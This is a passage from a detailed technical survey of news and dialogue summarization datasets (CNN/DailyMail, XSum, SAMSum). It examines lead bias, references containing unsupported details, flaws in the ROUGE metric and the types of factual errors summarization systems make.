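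The fourth sentence probably isn't why the Daily Mail's lead score is higher. Weighting the two scores by the number of test articles gives a combined lead score of 39.6, slightly below the 40.34 that See and colleagues got by taking three sentences from every article.

The combined score depends heavily on the mix of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The Daily Mail supplies 69% of the training articles but 90% of the test articles, because Hermann and colleagues took all their test articles from April 2015, when they collected nearly ten times as many from the Daily Mail as from CNN. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, the lead score would be about 37.1, and with equal shares it would be 34.9. A CNN/DailyMail score therefore mostly measures performance on Daily Mail articles, and a system that improved by five points on CNN articles alone would raise its average by only half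 a point.

Because the two sites differ, labelling each article with its source might improve a system's summaries. *A Closer Look at Data Bias in Neural Extractive Summarization Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a network that selects whole sentences. Labels naming the site raised ROUGE-1 from 41.31 to 41.41, while random labels lowered it to 41.19. The paper calls the benefit considerable, but 0.1 points is well within the ±0.25 margin that See and colleagues give for scores on this test set.

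### Why copying the first three sentences was hard to beat

See and colleagues' system, the pointer-generator network, was designed to write new sentences while still being able to copy words it had never seen in training. At each step it calculates p_gen, the probability of taking the next word from its vocabulary instead of the article. The probability of any word w is then:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ aᵢ, summed over every position i where w occurs in the article

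P_vocab(w) is the probability the network gives w among the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, and aᵢ is the share of attention it puts on position i of the article at that step. A rare name outside the vocabulary can still get a high probability from the second term. Because earlier systems tended to repeat themselves, the network also has a mechanism called coverage, which penalises it for returning to passages it has already used.

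With coverage, the network scored a ROUGE-1 of 39.53, about four points higher than the best earlier abstractive system, though that system used anonymised text. It still scored slightly lower than the article's first three sentences on all three ROUGE measures.

The network could reword but mostly copied. During training p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, but on test articles it averaged 0.17. See and colleagues think the difference arises because the network receives the correct previous words of the reference at every step in training, while in testing it has only its own. It copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the journalists. In much of the rest, it shortened sentences or joined fragments. It reworded most confidently in sports reports, perhaps because many of their highlights follow a template in which one team beats another by some score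 on some day.

See and colleagues attribute the result partly to the highlights being hard to predict, which makes copying the safer choice, as on Gigaword. They also tried METEOR, which credits synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches. The article's first three sentences still scored higher than the network's summaries, 22.21 to 18.72. The baseline gained slightly more from synonym matching than the network did (1.7 points against 1.4), so ROUGE's exact word matching can't be the only reason the baseline is strong.

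As on Newsroom, scores rise with the amount of copying in the references. Zhong and colleagues divided the test pairs into three groups by density. Their sentence-selecting system had a ROUGE-1 of 35.07 on the low-density group, 41.63 on the middle group and 46.48 on the high-density group. The 11-point difference between the low- and high-density groups is far larger than the differences between rival systems.

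In 2019, an article's first three sentences were still a hard baseline to beat. Gliwa and colleagues tested seven trained systems, and only Fast Abs RL, which picks sentences from the article and rewords each one, beat the baseline on all three ROUGE scores. It scored 40.99, 17.72 and 38.30, against 40.24, 17.44 and 34.90 for the baseline.

All seven systems beat the baseline on ROUGE-L, including two that were 1.5 points behind it on ROUGE-1, which looks wrong. Other teams report a ROUGE-L of about 36.5 for the same baseline, so Gliwa and colleagues may have scored its output as one long string instead of sentence by sentence. Against 36.5, most of the seven would have fallen short on ROUGE-L too, but Fast Abs RL would still have beaten the baseline.

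### How much position matters

Journalists often put the main facts first, a structure called the inverted pyramid. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) measured how closely CNN/DailyMail follows this structure by having people select the most important sentences in 100 of its articles. Nearly 60% of the selections were in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second third and about 15% in the last. However, people often disagree about which sentences matter.

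*Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2019) compared simple ways of choosing sentences to form a summary on nine datasets. Each method picked as many sentences as the reference had. One method took the sentences most similar in content to the rest of the text, as a rough measure of importance. The table shows ROUGE-1 for CNN/DailyMail and a set of medical papers whose abstracts serve as the references.

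| Sentences chosen | CNN/DailyMail | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Middle | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Last | 23.5 | 39.1 |
| Random | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Most similar to the rest | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| Extractive oracle | 51.5 | 58.2 |

On CNN/DailyMail, selecting the first sentences scores 12.5 points higher than selecting random ones, while selecting the sentences most similar to the rest of the text scores only about three points higher. On the medical papers, the first sentences score lower than random ones. Similarity is a crude measure of importance, so a better measure of content might close some of the gap on news. Still, a system trained on CNN/DailyMail can gain a lot just by learning to select the first sentences.

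Trained systems do seem to learn the rule of taking an article's first three sentences. Kryściński and colleagues scored 13 systems against both the highlights and those three sentences. ROUGE-1 ranged from 39.5 to 41.6 against the highlights and from 52.3 to 78.7 against the first three sentences. Some of this difference is expected, because texts copied from the same article tend to overlap. A fairer test is whether the systems' summaries resemble the opening more than the highlights do. The baseline, which copies the first three sentences, scored 40.24 against the highlights. F1 is the same whichever text serves as the reference, so the highlights also score 40.24 against the opening. All 13 systems scored higher than that.

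Other experiments support this. See and colleagues' network scored higher when given the first 400 words of each article than when given the first 800. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) describes earlier work by Kedzie and colleagues, who found that up to 58% of the sentences chosen by extractive systems came from the lead. Training the systems on documents with shuffled sentences considerably lowered their performance on news but not on other kinds of text.

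Zhong and colleagues found that their system was more accurate at picking out sentences near the front of an article. They also trained it on each of five datasets in turn and tested it on CNN/DailyMail. They compared datasets by the positions of the source sentences that best match the reference. They measured the similarity between two datasets as −log KL(P‖Q), where P and Q are the distributions of these positions in each dataset and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Higher values mean that the positions are more alike.

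| Training data | Similarity of positions to CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.41 | 18.71 |
| New York Times | 1.27 | 17.01 |
| Newsroom | 1.02 | 17.38 |
| Scientific papers, mixed fields | 0.51 | 11.46 |
| Medical papers | 0.38 | 9.68 |

Copying the first three sentences gives a ROUGE-2 of 17.53. The systems trained on other news datasets roughly match this, and those trained on papers score far below it. Position can't fully explain the gap, because papers also differ from news in vocabulary and subject. But a system that had learned to recognise important content in general would presumably not score so far below a rule that ignores content.

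This pattern may reflect how news is written rather than a fault in the dataset. If reporters put the main facts first, it makes sense for a program to select from there, and a dataset without this pattern would misrepresent news. The human selections that Kryściński and colleagues collected partly support this view, but about 40% of what people considered important came after the first third of the article, and the first three sentences are only about a tenth of a typical article.

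Both websites publish news, but the lead scores 11 points lower on one than on the other, so the strength of the baseline must also depend on how each site writes its articles and highlights. This is no problem for someone who wants to summarise Daily Mail stories. But a CNN/DailyMail score is weak evidence of whether a system can find the main points of an unfamiliar text, because a system can get nearly all of that score from sentence position.

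Discouraging systems from relying on position has not helped much so far. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) presents a training method for this purpose and tests it on XSum, where lead bias is much weaker. After training on CNN/DailyMail, the new system beat an ordinary one by 0.29 points and one trained with shuffled sentences by 0.14 points on the average of the three ROUGE scores. These gains are small, so relying less on position doesn't, by itself, seem to make a system much better at judging content.

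### Leftover web text

Some references contain text that was never part of the highlights. One reference has three bullets on the case for giving the footballer Michael Carrick a place in the England team, and a fourth that links to another story: "READ: Carrick and Man United team-mates enjoy second Christmas party." Kryściński and colleagues searched for patterns of this kind and found links, placeholder text, stray HTML code and uninformative passages. They estimate that these affect 0.47% of the training references, 5.92% of the validation references and 4.19% of the test references. The true figures may be higher, because their method catches only flaws that follow a recognisable pattern.

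The problem is about nine times as common in the test set as in the training set. The Daily Mail's larger share of the test set could explain only a little of this, even if all the flawed references came from that site. A more likely cause is a change in the websites' page layouts. The test articles date from April 2015 and the validation articles from March 2015, while the training articles go back to 2007 for CNN and 2010 for the Daily Mail.

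The effect on scores is probably small. The real highlights in the Carrick reference have 30 words, and the link adds ten. A system that reproduced the highlights exactly would get a ROUGE-1 F1 of 86 instead of 100. For a more typical system summary of 60 words, the link raises the combined length of the two texts from 90 words to 100, so F1 falls by a tenth if none of the added words match. That is about four points on a pair that would otherwise score 40. If every flawed test reference had the same effect, the average over the test set would fall by less than 0.2 points. Most systems would lose about the same amount, because such links were rare in their training data and they are unlikely to generate them.

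## XSum: the article's opening sentence as the reference

On CNN/DailyMail, See and colleagues' network mostly copied from the article and still scored below its first three sentences. Narayan and colleagues partly blamed the data, arguing that the large news datasets favour systems that pick out whole sentences, so abstractive systems trained on them lag behind or reword very little. In 2018 they released XSum, short for "extreme summarization", with references that are hard to piece together by copying.

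### An introduction becomes a reference

A BBC news article opens with a sentence that introduces the story. The article's author usually writes it, and the page's HTML labels it "story-body_introduction", so a program can find it easily. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They used the labelled sentence from each article as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source.

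A system's task on XSum is to answer "What is the article about?" in one sentence. This differs from writing a headline, which is meant to get people to read the story. *What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019) adds that BBC readers see the introduction, often in bold, just before the rest of the article, whereas Newsroom's descriptions are not visible to readers. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021), which collects BBC articles in 44 languages, also describes the bold opening as a professional summary of the main story. But *PrefixNLI* (2025), a paper on preventing factual errors in summaries, states that XSum references "are not actual summaries". Both views have some merit, because the sentence gives hurried readers the main news but also introduces the names and circumstances that other readers need to follow the next paragraph.

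Automatic collection also produced some bad pairs. Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, found that XSum references that are very short for their articles are often just category labels such as "Sports". They read 40 XSum pairs with unusually high or low compression or copying and judged 17 low quality, though typical pairs are probably better.

Narayan and colleagues randomly split the XSum articles, with 90% for training and 5% each for validation and testing. A long-running story such as an election can therefore have articles in both the training and test sets, so the training data may contain the names and dates in a test reference. In CNN/DailyMail, the test articles are all later than the training articles.

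### Copying whole sentences scores poorly

One XSum article is about an accident near Lisbon. Its reference begins "A man and a child have been killed" and adds that a light aircraft had made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. In the article, the child is a "young girl" and the light aircraft is a "small recreational plane". Six of the reference's 21 words do not occur in the article: "child", "have", "killed", "light", "aircraft" and "Portugal".

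This is fairly typical. Across the test set, 35.76% of the single words and 83.45% of the word pairs in the references don't appear in the article, compared with about 17% and 54% in CNN/DailyMail. Bommasani and Cardie confirm that XSum is more abstractive than most news datasets, but suggest that TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with their authors' own short summaries, might suit Narayan and colleagues' purpose better. TL;DR is slightly more abstractive and has 15 times as many text-summary pairs, though they estimate that at least a fifth of those pairs are poor.

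The table shows several methods' scores on XSum. ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together in blocks. T-ConvS2S is Narayan and colleagues' version of it, which also receives information about the article's topics.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Novel words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 15.16 | 1.78 | 11.27 | 0% |
| Lead baseline (first remaining sentence) | 16.30 | 1.60 | 11.95 | 0% |
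| Extractive oracle (best single sentence) | 29.79 | 8.81 | 22.66 | 0% |
| Recurrent network without copying | 28.42 | 8.77 | 22.48 | 36.7% |
| Pointer-generator | 29.70 | 9.21 | 23.24 | 27.4% |
| ConvS2S | 31.27 | 11.07 | 25.23 | 31.3% |
| T-ConvS2S | 31.89 | 11.54 | 25.75 | 30.7% |
| References | – | – | – | 35.8% |

XSum removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference, so the lead baseline copies what was originally the second sentence. This baseline beats a random sentence by only 1.1 points of ROUGE-1, whereas on CNN/DailyMail the first sentences beat random ones by 12.5. Copying the first sentence of the complete XSum article would score 100, so the small gap does not mean that the BBC spreads its main facts evenly through an article.

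On XSum, the pointer-generator network beats the oracle on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L and almost equals it on ROUGE-1. Adding coverage, which helped on CNN/DailyMail, lowers its scores on XSum. When trained on CNN/DailyMail, the network copies more than 85% of its four-word runs from the article, but when trained on XSum, it copies only 4%. Its heavy copying on CNN/DailyMail therefore came mostly from the references it learned from, not from a limit in its design.

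Copying whole sentences scores poorly on XSum, but a system can still score well by copying the right words. About 64% of the words in the references also appear in the source, so an output of only those words would get an F1 of about 78, compared with about 62 on Gigaword.

The recurrent network without copying produces more novel words than the journalists do, but some of them introduce made-up details. For an article about the football manager Dick Advocaat leaving Sunderland, its summary was about a former striker called Andre Mccormack.

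### What disappears with the opening sentence

Without its opening sentence, a BBC article starts in the middle, whereas a CNN article is still complete without its bullet points. For example, the source text for the Lisbon accident begins with authorities saying where "the incident" took place, without first explaining what it was. Little is lost in this case, because later sentences mention the plane, the emergency landing and the two deaths, and anyone who knows where Lisbon is can supply "Portugal".

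More is lost in an article about the politician Zac Goldsmith. The reference is "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ...". The next sentence calls him "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", so without the first sentence the article opens with an unnamed MP. Later paragraphs include his name, the race for mayor and the Tory nomination, but not the year of the election. The closest is a remark that the current mayor will step down "next year", which was clear to readers on the day but doesn't identify the year in an undated text.

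Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use this example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* and class "2016" as unsupported. They explain that journalists wrote the XSum references as introductions, so the references often contain true information that is missing from the source.

Journalists usually give a person's full name and role at the first mention and a shorter form afterwards, so these details are especially likely to be lost when the opening sentence is removed from the article. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries by asking questions about them, gives an example where the source has only "Ms Wood" but the reference identifies her as Leanne Wood, leader of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Hasan and colleagues, whose raters found additional information in about 72% of the XSum references they checked, describe the same pattern in their own BBC dataset.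 In more than three-quarters of the summaries there that contained something extra, it was a detail such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One summary had "President-elect Joe Biden", but the article never gave the name "Joe".

Training raises the probability of every word in the reference, including details missing from the source, such as "2016". A system can improve on those words only by learning to supply plausible details from elsewhere. Those details are sometimes correct. Maynez and colleagues tested a version of the language model GPT that also wrote "2016" for this article, but it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and described him as seeking the Labour nomination. The pointer-generator called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The first name probably came from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP for much of the period the dataset covers.

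XSum's references include details that the source doesn't support, so a system can lose points by keeping to the source. *PrefixNLI* presents a method in which a second model checks, as a summary is being written, whether the source supports the text so far, and makes unsupported continuations less likely. With the smallest of three Llama 3 models, this raised the share of supported sentences on XSum from 66.7% to 74.8% but lowered ROUGE-L from 14.4 to 13.6. The drops in ROUGE-L were smaller with the two larger models (0.2 and 0.4 points). On CNN/DailyMail, the method raised the smallest model's ROUGE-L from 18.9 to 19.8.

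Because of this weakness, the dataset is also used to test whether models can spot unsupported statements. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large language models, uses 1,250 summaries of XSum articles for this purpose. Each summary has a human judgment of whether the article supports it, so the test does not depend on resemblance to the reference.

### Two tests with human readers

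Narayan and colleagues used human judges as well as ROUGE. They took 50 random test articles and compared the references with summaries from four methods. In the first test, participants saw an article with two of the five summaries and chose the better one, based on how informative and well written it was. Three people judged each pair. A method's score is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, so zero means it won half of them.

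For the second test, Narayan and colleagues wrote two factual questions per article, 100 in total. Five participants answered them using one method's summary, without seeing the article or the reference. A correct answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

| Summary | Preference score | Comparisons won | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.431 | 72% | 97.23% |
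| T-ConvS2S | 0.037 | 52% | 46.05% |
| Extractive oracle | −0.121 | 44% | 15.70% |
| ConvS2S | −0.130 | 44% | 30.90% |
| Pointer-generator | −0.218 | 39% | 21.40% |

The references clearly won the preference test but lost more than a quarter of their comparisons. The paper's abstract says that T-ConvS2S outperforms the oracle in human evaluation. The question-answering test supports this claim, but the difference between the two in the preference test is not statistically significant.

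Narayan and colleagues wrote those questions "just by reading the summary", meaning the reference, on the assumption that it contains the article's most important content. The references' score of 97.23% therefore shows only that people can find an answer in the sentence it came from. For the other methods, the test measures how much of the reference they recover. A summary of different but equally important facts would score badly, as would a faithful summary if a question required a detail found only in the reference.

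The 2019 paper repeated both tests on the most abstractive third of Newsroom. Participants preferred the oracle's extracts to the references, with scores of 0.473 and 0.130, but they scored 90.98% on the questions when reading the references and 41.31% when reading the extracts. The extracts were longer, which may have helped them in the preference test but should also have helped participants answer the questions.

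The question test is still useful for comparing systems because it can detect errors that word overlap misses. In the Sunderland reference, Dick Advocaat has resigned. In the pointer-generator's summary the club has appointed him, and in ConvS2S's it has sacked him. Both summaries contain his name, but readers of either could not correctly answer "Who has resigned?" Adding topic information to ConvS2S raised the question score by 15 points but ROUGE-1 by only 0.6.

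However, two questions can leave the main point of a story untested. In one reference, church leaders appeal to a residents' group to call off a protest against an Orange Order parade. The questions are where the protest is supposed to happen and what it is against. T-ConvS2S wrote that North Belfast had seen a protest "over a protest against the Orange Order". A reader could get most of the credit for answering the questions from this summary, although it leaves out the appeal and reports a planned protest as a past one.

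Two other studies asked people about the references directly, which avoids the circularity. In a 2019 paper, Narayan and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 XSum references against its article. Of the ratings, 68% were informative, 26% partly informative and 6% uninformative. One of the lowest-rated references just announces match reports from Saturday's Scottish football. In Hasan and colleagues' study, two raters agreed that the reference conveyed what the article was about in 92% of XSum pairs, compared with 98% for CNN/DailyMail. Most XSum references therefore reasonably answer the question behind the dataset, which is what the article is about.

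### One broadcaster's style

Narayan and colleagues write that "XSum is not diverse", since every article comes from the BBC and every reference is a single sentence, but they consider it large enough to train neural networks. This uniformity makes the references easier to predict.

The abstractive third of Newsroom is a good comparison because it looks about as difficult as XSum by the usual measures. Its references have 38% novel words, its lead baseline has a ROUGE-1 of 15.44 and its oracle 29.85, all close to the XSum figures. Yet the pointer-generator, trained with the same settings on each dataset, scored 17.61 on Newsroom and 29.70 on XSum, despite having 60% more training pairs for Newsroom. The 2019 paper attributes the gap to Newsroom's mix of publishers' styles and to its descriptions, which often hint at a story without telling it, as in "Things were beginning to get ugly in the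 Democratic race". The experiment can't separate the two effects.

BBC introductions share grammar and short formulas, but rarely long stretches of text. Almost no run of more than ten words in the test references also occurs in the training references, whereas in the Newsroom group more than 4% of such runs do. Of 15 XSum references printed in the 2019 paper, nine use the present perfect: police "have released" images, tributes "have been paid", a party "have accused" its rivals. Two of the 15 end with "has said" or "it has been revealed".

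A system can earn points for these habits while getting the news wrong. For the Goldsmith article, the pointer-generator wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London to ...". With stemming, eight of its 19 words match the reference, for a ROUGE-1 of 45.7. The only matching word pair is "has been", and without those two words the score would be 34.3. The oracle scored 34.1 on this article with a sentence that names three rival candidates but not Goldsmith, because it happens to contain "will contest the election for the".

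Models that have not trained on BBC introductions lack this advantage. *PrefixNLI* gave three Llama 3 models instructions but no examples, and their ROUGE-L scores were between 14.3 and 14.9 before any correction for unsupported content. These scores are slightly above the lead baseline's 11.95 and well below the 21.72 of the pointer-generator with coverage, the weakest trained network in 2018. The Llama scores come from a sample of 2,500 test articles, and differences in output length may explain part of the gap. But the Llama models are much more capable language models than the 2018 networks, so much of the gap probably comes from a lack of training on how the BBC words its opening sentences and which details it includes.

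## SAMSum: commissioned summaries of invented chats

For SAMSum, Samsung's research institute commissioned the chats as well as the reference summaries. This let Gliwa and colleagues avoid the bylines, leftover links and missing opening sentences of the news datasets. But they found that systems could score well on their dataset with summaries that people considered poor.

### How the chats and summaries came about

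Gliwa and colleagues wanted to summarise conversations from apps such as WhatsApp and Messenger, and first looked for an existing collection. They found internet chat rooms too technical, comment threads and meeting transcripts too long, and film dialogue lacking in context. Some other dialogues read like spoken conversation, such as one between a petrol station assistant and a customer.

Linguists fluent in English made up the chats for SAMSum, with one person writing all sides of each conversation. They were asked to make the chats resemble their own messages, with the same mix of gossip, arrangements to meet, politics and university assignments. They could include slang, emoticons and typos. The dataset contains 16,369 chats of 3 to 30 messages, about three-quarters of them between two people.

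Language experts then wrote one summary of each chat. Their instructions were to keep it rather short, extract the important information, include the speakers' names, and write in the third person. The first two leave length and content largely to the writer's judgment, but the other two make the references resemble one another.

In one chat, Blair reminds Chuck that they are seeing their wedding planner after work at Nonna Rita's. Chuck asks if he can order the seafood tagliatelle he has been dreaming about since their last visit, and they laugh about spaghetti that ended up on a white blouse. The reference summary gives the appointment and adds that the tagliatelle there "are very good", but leaves out the blouse. Another writer could easily have left out the tagliatelle too.

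Every message begins with its sender's name and a colon. The team looked for misspelt names, such as "Goerge" for "George", and had linguists check them. A system therefore rarely has to work out who is speaking, as it might with a recording.

Two linguists checked 50 of the chats. A chat passed if it could have appeared in a messenger app and a person could reasonably summarise it. They agreed that 94% of the chats passed, compared with only 28% in a similar check of the existing collections.

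This comparison favours SAMSum, because many of the other dialogues never came from a messenger app. The linguists also had no real private chats for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those would have passed. With a sample of 50, the true pass rate for SAMSum could be from about 84% to 98%.

An invented chat can also be plausible but unlike most real ones. Friends leave things unsaid because they remember earlier conversations, but someone inventing both sides may put everything the reader needs into the text. Real chats are therefore probably harder to summarise than SAMSum's.

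### Copying messages from the chat

A chat has no obvious equivalent of a news article's first three sentences, so Gliwa and colleagues tried several simple ways of choosing messages.

| Messages copied | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 31.40 | 8.68 | 29.42 |
| First five | 32.02 | 9.53 | 30.07 |
| Three from the middle | 28.04 | 6.57 | 26.13 |
| Three longest | 32.46 | 10.27 | 29.92 |
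| All longer than 30 characters | 29.61 | 10.28 | 27.71 |
| All from the most active speaker | 26.54 | 8.55 | 24.57 |

They expected the first three messages to score poorly because conversations usually open with greetings. But in SAMSum the greeting often comes in the same message as a question or news, and sometimes there is no greeting. This may be partly because the writers were inventing chats for a purpose and got to the point quickly. The three longest messages scored best on ROUGE-1 by a small margin and became the standard baseline.

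Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *DialogSum*, compared SAMSum with the news datasets. About 33% of the words in SAMSum's references are novel, close to XSum's 36%, but copying from the source scores much higher on SAMSum. The first three messages score about twice as high as XSum's lead baseline, and the extractive oracle reaches 44.60, compared with 29.79 on XSum.

The speakers' names help explain this. The baselines copy the name at the start of each message, and the references nearly always contain those names. In one chat, Lilly is running late and Gabriel offers to order for her. The three longest messages score 38 on ROUGE-1, but would score 31 without the names.

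All the trained systems beat the baseline, and the best reached a ROUGE-1 of 45.41. The pointer-generator network scored 40.08 after training on 14,732 chats, compared with 38.72 on CNN/DailyMail, where it had about twenty times as many training pairs.

### The red roses

In another chat, Paul asks Cindy what colour flowers he should get. She rules out yellow and pink. When he presses her for a colour and a type, she answers "ugh, red roses!" The reference is "paul will buy red roses following cindy's advice". The table shows the summaries from four systems.

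| System summary | What is wrong with it | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L |
|---|---|---|
| cindy is buying red roses. cindy will buy red | Wrong buyer | 56 / 38 / 44 |
| cindy is going to buy red roses | Wrong buyer | 50 / 29 / 38 |
| paul and cindy don't like red roses | False | 47 / 13 / 35 |
| paul asks cindy what color flowers should buy | Omits the answer and a "he" | 35 / 0 / 24 |

The only summary without a false statement has the lowest scores. Gliwa and colleagues single out the last two rows as an example of how ROUGE can mislead.

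The scoring program splits words at apostrophes, so the reference has nine words and each of these two summaries has eight. The false one shares "paul", "cindy", "red" and "roses" with the reference, for an F1 of 2 × 4 ÷ (9 + 8), or 0.47. The more accurate one shares "paul", "cindy" and "buy", for 6 ÷ 17, or 0.35. The two names contribute 0.24 to each score. The false summary also gets credit for "red" and "roses", although it reports the opposite of Cindy's choice.

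Many SAMSum references say that one named person will do something, often for another. A system can match most of the words by getting the names and the activity right, but the meaning depends on who does what. In another chat, Randolph asks Maya to buy him earplugs while she is at the pharmacy. One system wrote "randolph will buy some earplugs for maya", which scores 63 on ROUGE-1. Swapping the names would correct the summary but leave ROUGE-1 unchanged, as with the headline about Iran. ROUGE-2 would rise from 24 to 47 and ROUGE-L from 42 to 63. The incorrect summary still scores above the best system's average on all three measures.

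Some chats are so simple that a system can reproduce the reference exactly, as two systems did with the reference "eve, charlie and nicole are meeting at the entrance".

*Controllable Abstractive Dialogue Summarization with Sketch Supervision* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes two correct summaries of the roses chat from later systems. The paper's system, CODS, produced "Paul wants to buy red roses". BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, produced a summary stating that Paul wants red roses and Cindy doesn't want pink or yellow ones. Scored in the same way, these get a ROUGE-1 of 53 and 35, both below the 56 of the top summary in the table, which names the wrong buyer.

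### High scores and low ratings

Gliwa and colleagues also had two linguists rate summaries of news articles and chats. The linguists gave a summary 1 if it was understandable and gave a brief overview, 0 if it was incomplete or contained some mistakes, and −1 if it was poor, irrelevant or senseless. A third person settled the 11 cases where one linguist gave 1 and the other −1.

| Summaries | Number | Mean human rating | ROUGE-1 |
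|---|---|---|---|
| **News, all** | 100 | 0.18 | 39.76 |
| Fast Abs RL | 50 | 0.33 | 42.33 |
| DynamicConv | 50 | 0.03 | 37.19 |
| **Chats, all** | 150 | −0.503 | 43.53 |
| Fast Abs RL | 50 | −0.55 | 42.16 |
| Fast Abs RL Enhanced | 50 | −0.63 | 39.79 |
| DynamicConv with GPT-2 | 50 | −0.33 | 48.63 |

The paper's text reverses the sample sizes, giving 150 for news and 100 for chats. The table is almost certainly right, because its rows add up and the p-values reported for the correlations fit its numbers.

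On average, the chat summaries scored nearly four points higher than the news summaries on ROUGE-1, but people rated them much lower. These averages cover different systems, so the fairest comparison is Fast Abs RL, which was tested on both kinds of text. Its ROUGE-1 was about 42 on both, but its average human rating was 0.33 on news and −0.55 on chats.

One likely reason is that a system can summarise news by copying whole sentences, which usually remain true and readable. In a chat, it has to replace "I" and "you" with the right names and combine a question with an answer that comes several messages later. The linguists may also have judged chats more strictly, because errors are easier to find in a short text. They agreed more on chats than on news, with a weighted kappa of 0.51 against 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

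The paper also concludes that ROUGE reflects quality much better for news than for chats, because ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings on news and 0.32 on chats. This evidence is weaker, because with samples of this size, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the true correlations were equal.

ROUGE-1 also ranked the three chat systems in the same order as the linguists did. So the clearest finding is that scores on chats cannot be compared with scores on news, rather than that ROUGE cannot rank chat systems.

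The ranking is based on only 50 summaries per system. Fast Abs RL rewords each message separately, so the other speaker's name may be missing from its input. The enhanced version adds the other speakers' names to every message. This raised ROUGE-1 from 40.96 to 41.95 on the full test set, but the enhanced version scored lower than the original in the rated sample.

### Which mistakes systems make

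By 2021, most systems for summarising chats started from a large pre-trained language model. In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) sorted the mistakes that three of these systems made on 100 SAMSum chats into eight types. The table shows the share of summaries with each type of mistake, along with the human rating for faithfulness and the ROUGE-1 score on the test set.

| | BART | Pegasus | T5 |
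|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 55% | 56% | 63% |
| Wrong person or unclear pronoun | 37% | 25% | 46% |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 14% | 16% | 8% |
| Redundant information | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| Wrong object | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong degree of certainty ("is" for "may be") | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Wrong or missing "not" | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Wrong tense | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Faithfulness, from 1 to 10 | 5.54 | 6.26 | 5.42 |
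| ROUGE-1 | 51.74 | 48.04 | 48.41 |

BART has the highest ROUGE-1, but it names the wrong person more often than Pegasus and has a lower faithfulness rating, so in this case ROUGE ranks the better system second.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, object that this scheme compares summaries with the reference instead of the whole chat. Tang and colleagues say their annotators also had the chat, but they define missing information as something the reference has and the summary lacks. Some of that 55% may therefore reflect a different choice of what to include, whereas naming the wrong buyer is a mistake whichever details the reference writer chose.

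Tang and colleagues also tried to reduce these mistakes by training the models to tell good summaries from corrupted ones, including some with swapped nouns, and to recognise whether two words came from the same speaker. This cut BART's wrong-person errors from 37% to 17% and raised its ROUGE-1 by two points to 53.89. Accuracy and ROUGE can therefore improve together, but a reader could not infer from the ROUGE gain that these errors had halved.

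Wang and colleagues had people check the summaries that BART and three systems built on it produced for 150 test chats. Between 36% and 50% of each system's summaries contained a factual error, most often about who did something or to whom. In one chat, Winnie tells her grandchild Freddie that "Nanna has broken her leg", meaning herself. One system wrote that Winnie's Nanna had broken her leg.

The three systems built on BART used extra information about topics, conversation structure or which expressions refer to the same person. The share of their summaries that contained errors was about ten percentage points higher than for plain BART, although Wang and colleagues describe them as better on ROUGE. However, Tang and colleagues list one of the three at 49.52 on ROUGE-1, below their own BART model.

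*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) reports factual errors in 33.3% of the sentences that systems wrote for SAMSum. Many of these errors came from pronouns copied from the chat without the context that made them clear. BART made fewer errors than two systems with higher ROUGE scores.

### Mistakes in the references

Wang and colleagues checked the references for the same 150 chats and found factual errors in about 17% of them. They blame the procedure, in which one person wrote each summary and nobody verified it. Some of the errors are typos. Wu and colleagues print a reference about Celia and Mike's holiday plans that at one point calls Mike "Mark", so a system that used the right name there would lose a match.

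Wu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate summaries from −1 to 1 for consistency with the chat. The references averaged 0.74, CODS 0.69 and BART 0.65. The references' average is probably too high, because the team discarded ratings from anyone who had given a reference −1, assuming that they weren't paying attention. The ratings are also noisy. Summaries that copied the longest message word for word got only 0.70, although they could hardly contradict the chat.

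A subtler problem is that a summary can present a speaker's claim as fact, which *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) calls viewpoint distortion. The reference about Nonna Rita's, for example, presents Chuck's enthusiasm for the tagliatelle as a fact about the restaurant. This is harmless in a chat about dinner, but Ramnath and colleagues point out that it matters when a customer is talking to a bank. They found it in 20.8% of a Llama model's summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant.

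They also looked for summaries that assume a speaker's gender or race. They found none in their main data, where the speakers are called "Human" and "Assistant", but did find this mistake in a preliminary look at other datasets, including SAMSum. The instruction to write in the third person probably encourages it, since a writer who wants to use a pronoun has to guess the speaker's gender from the name.

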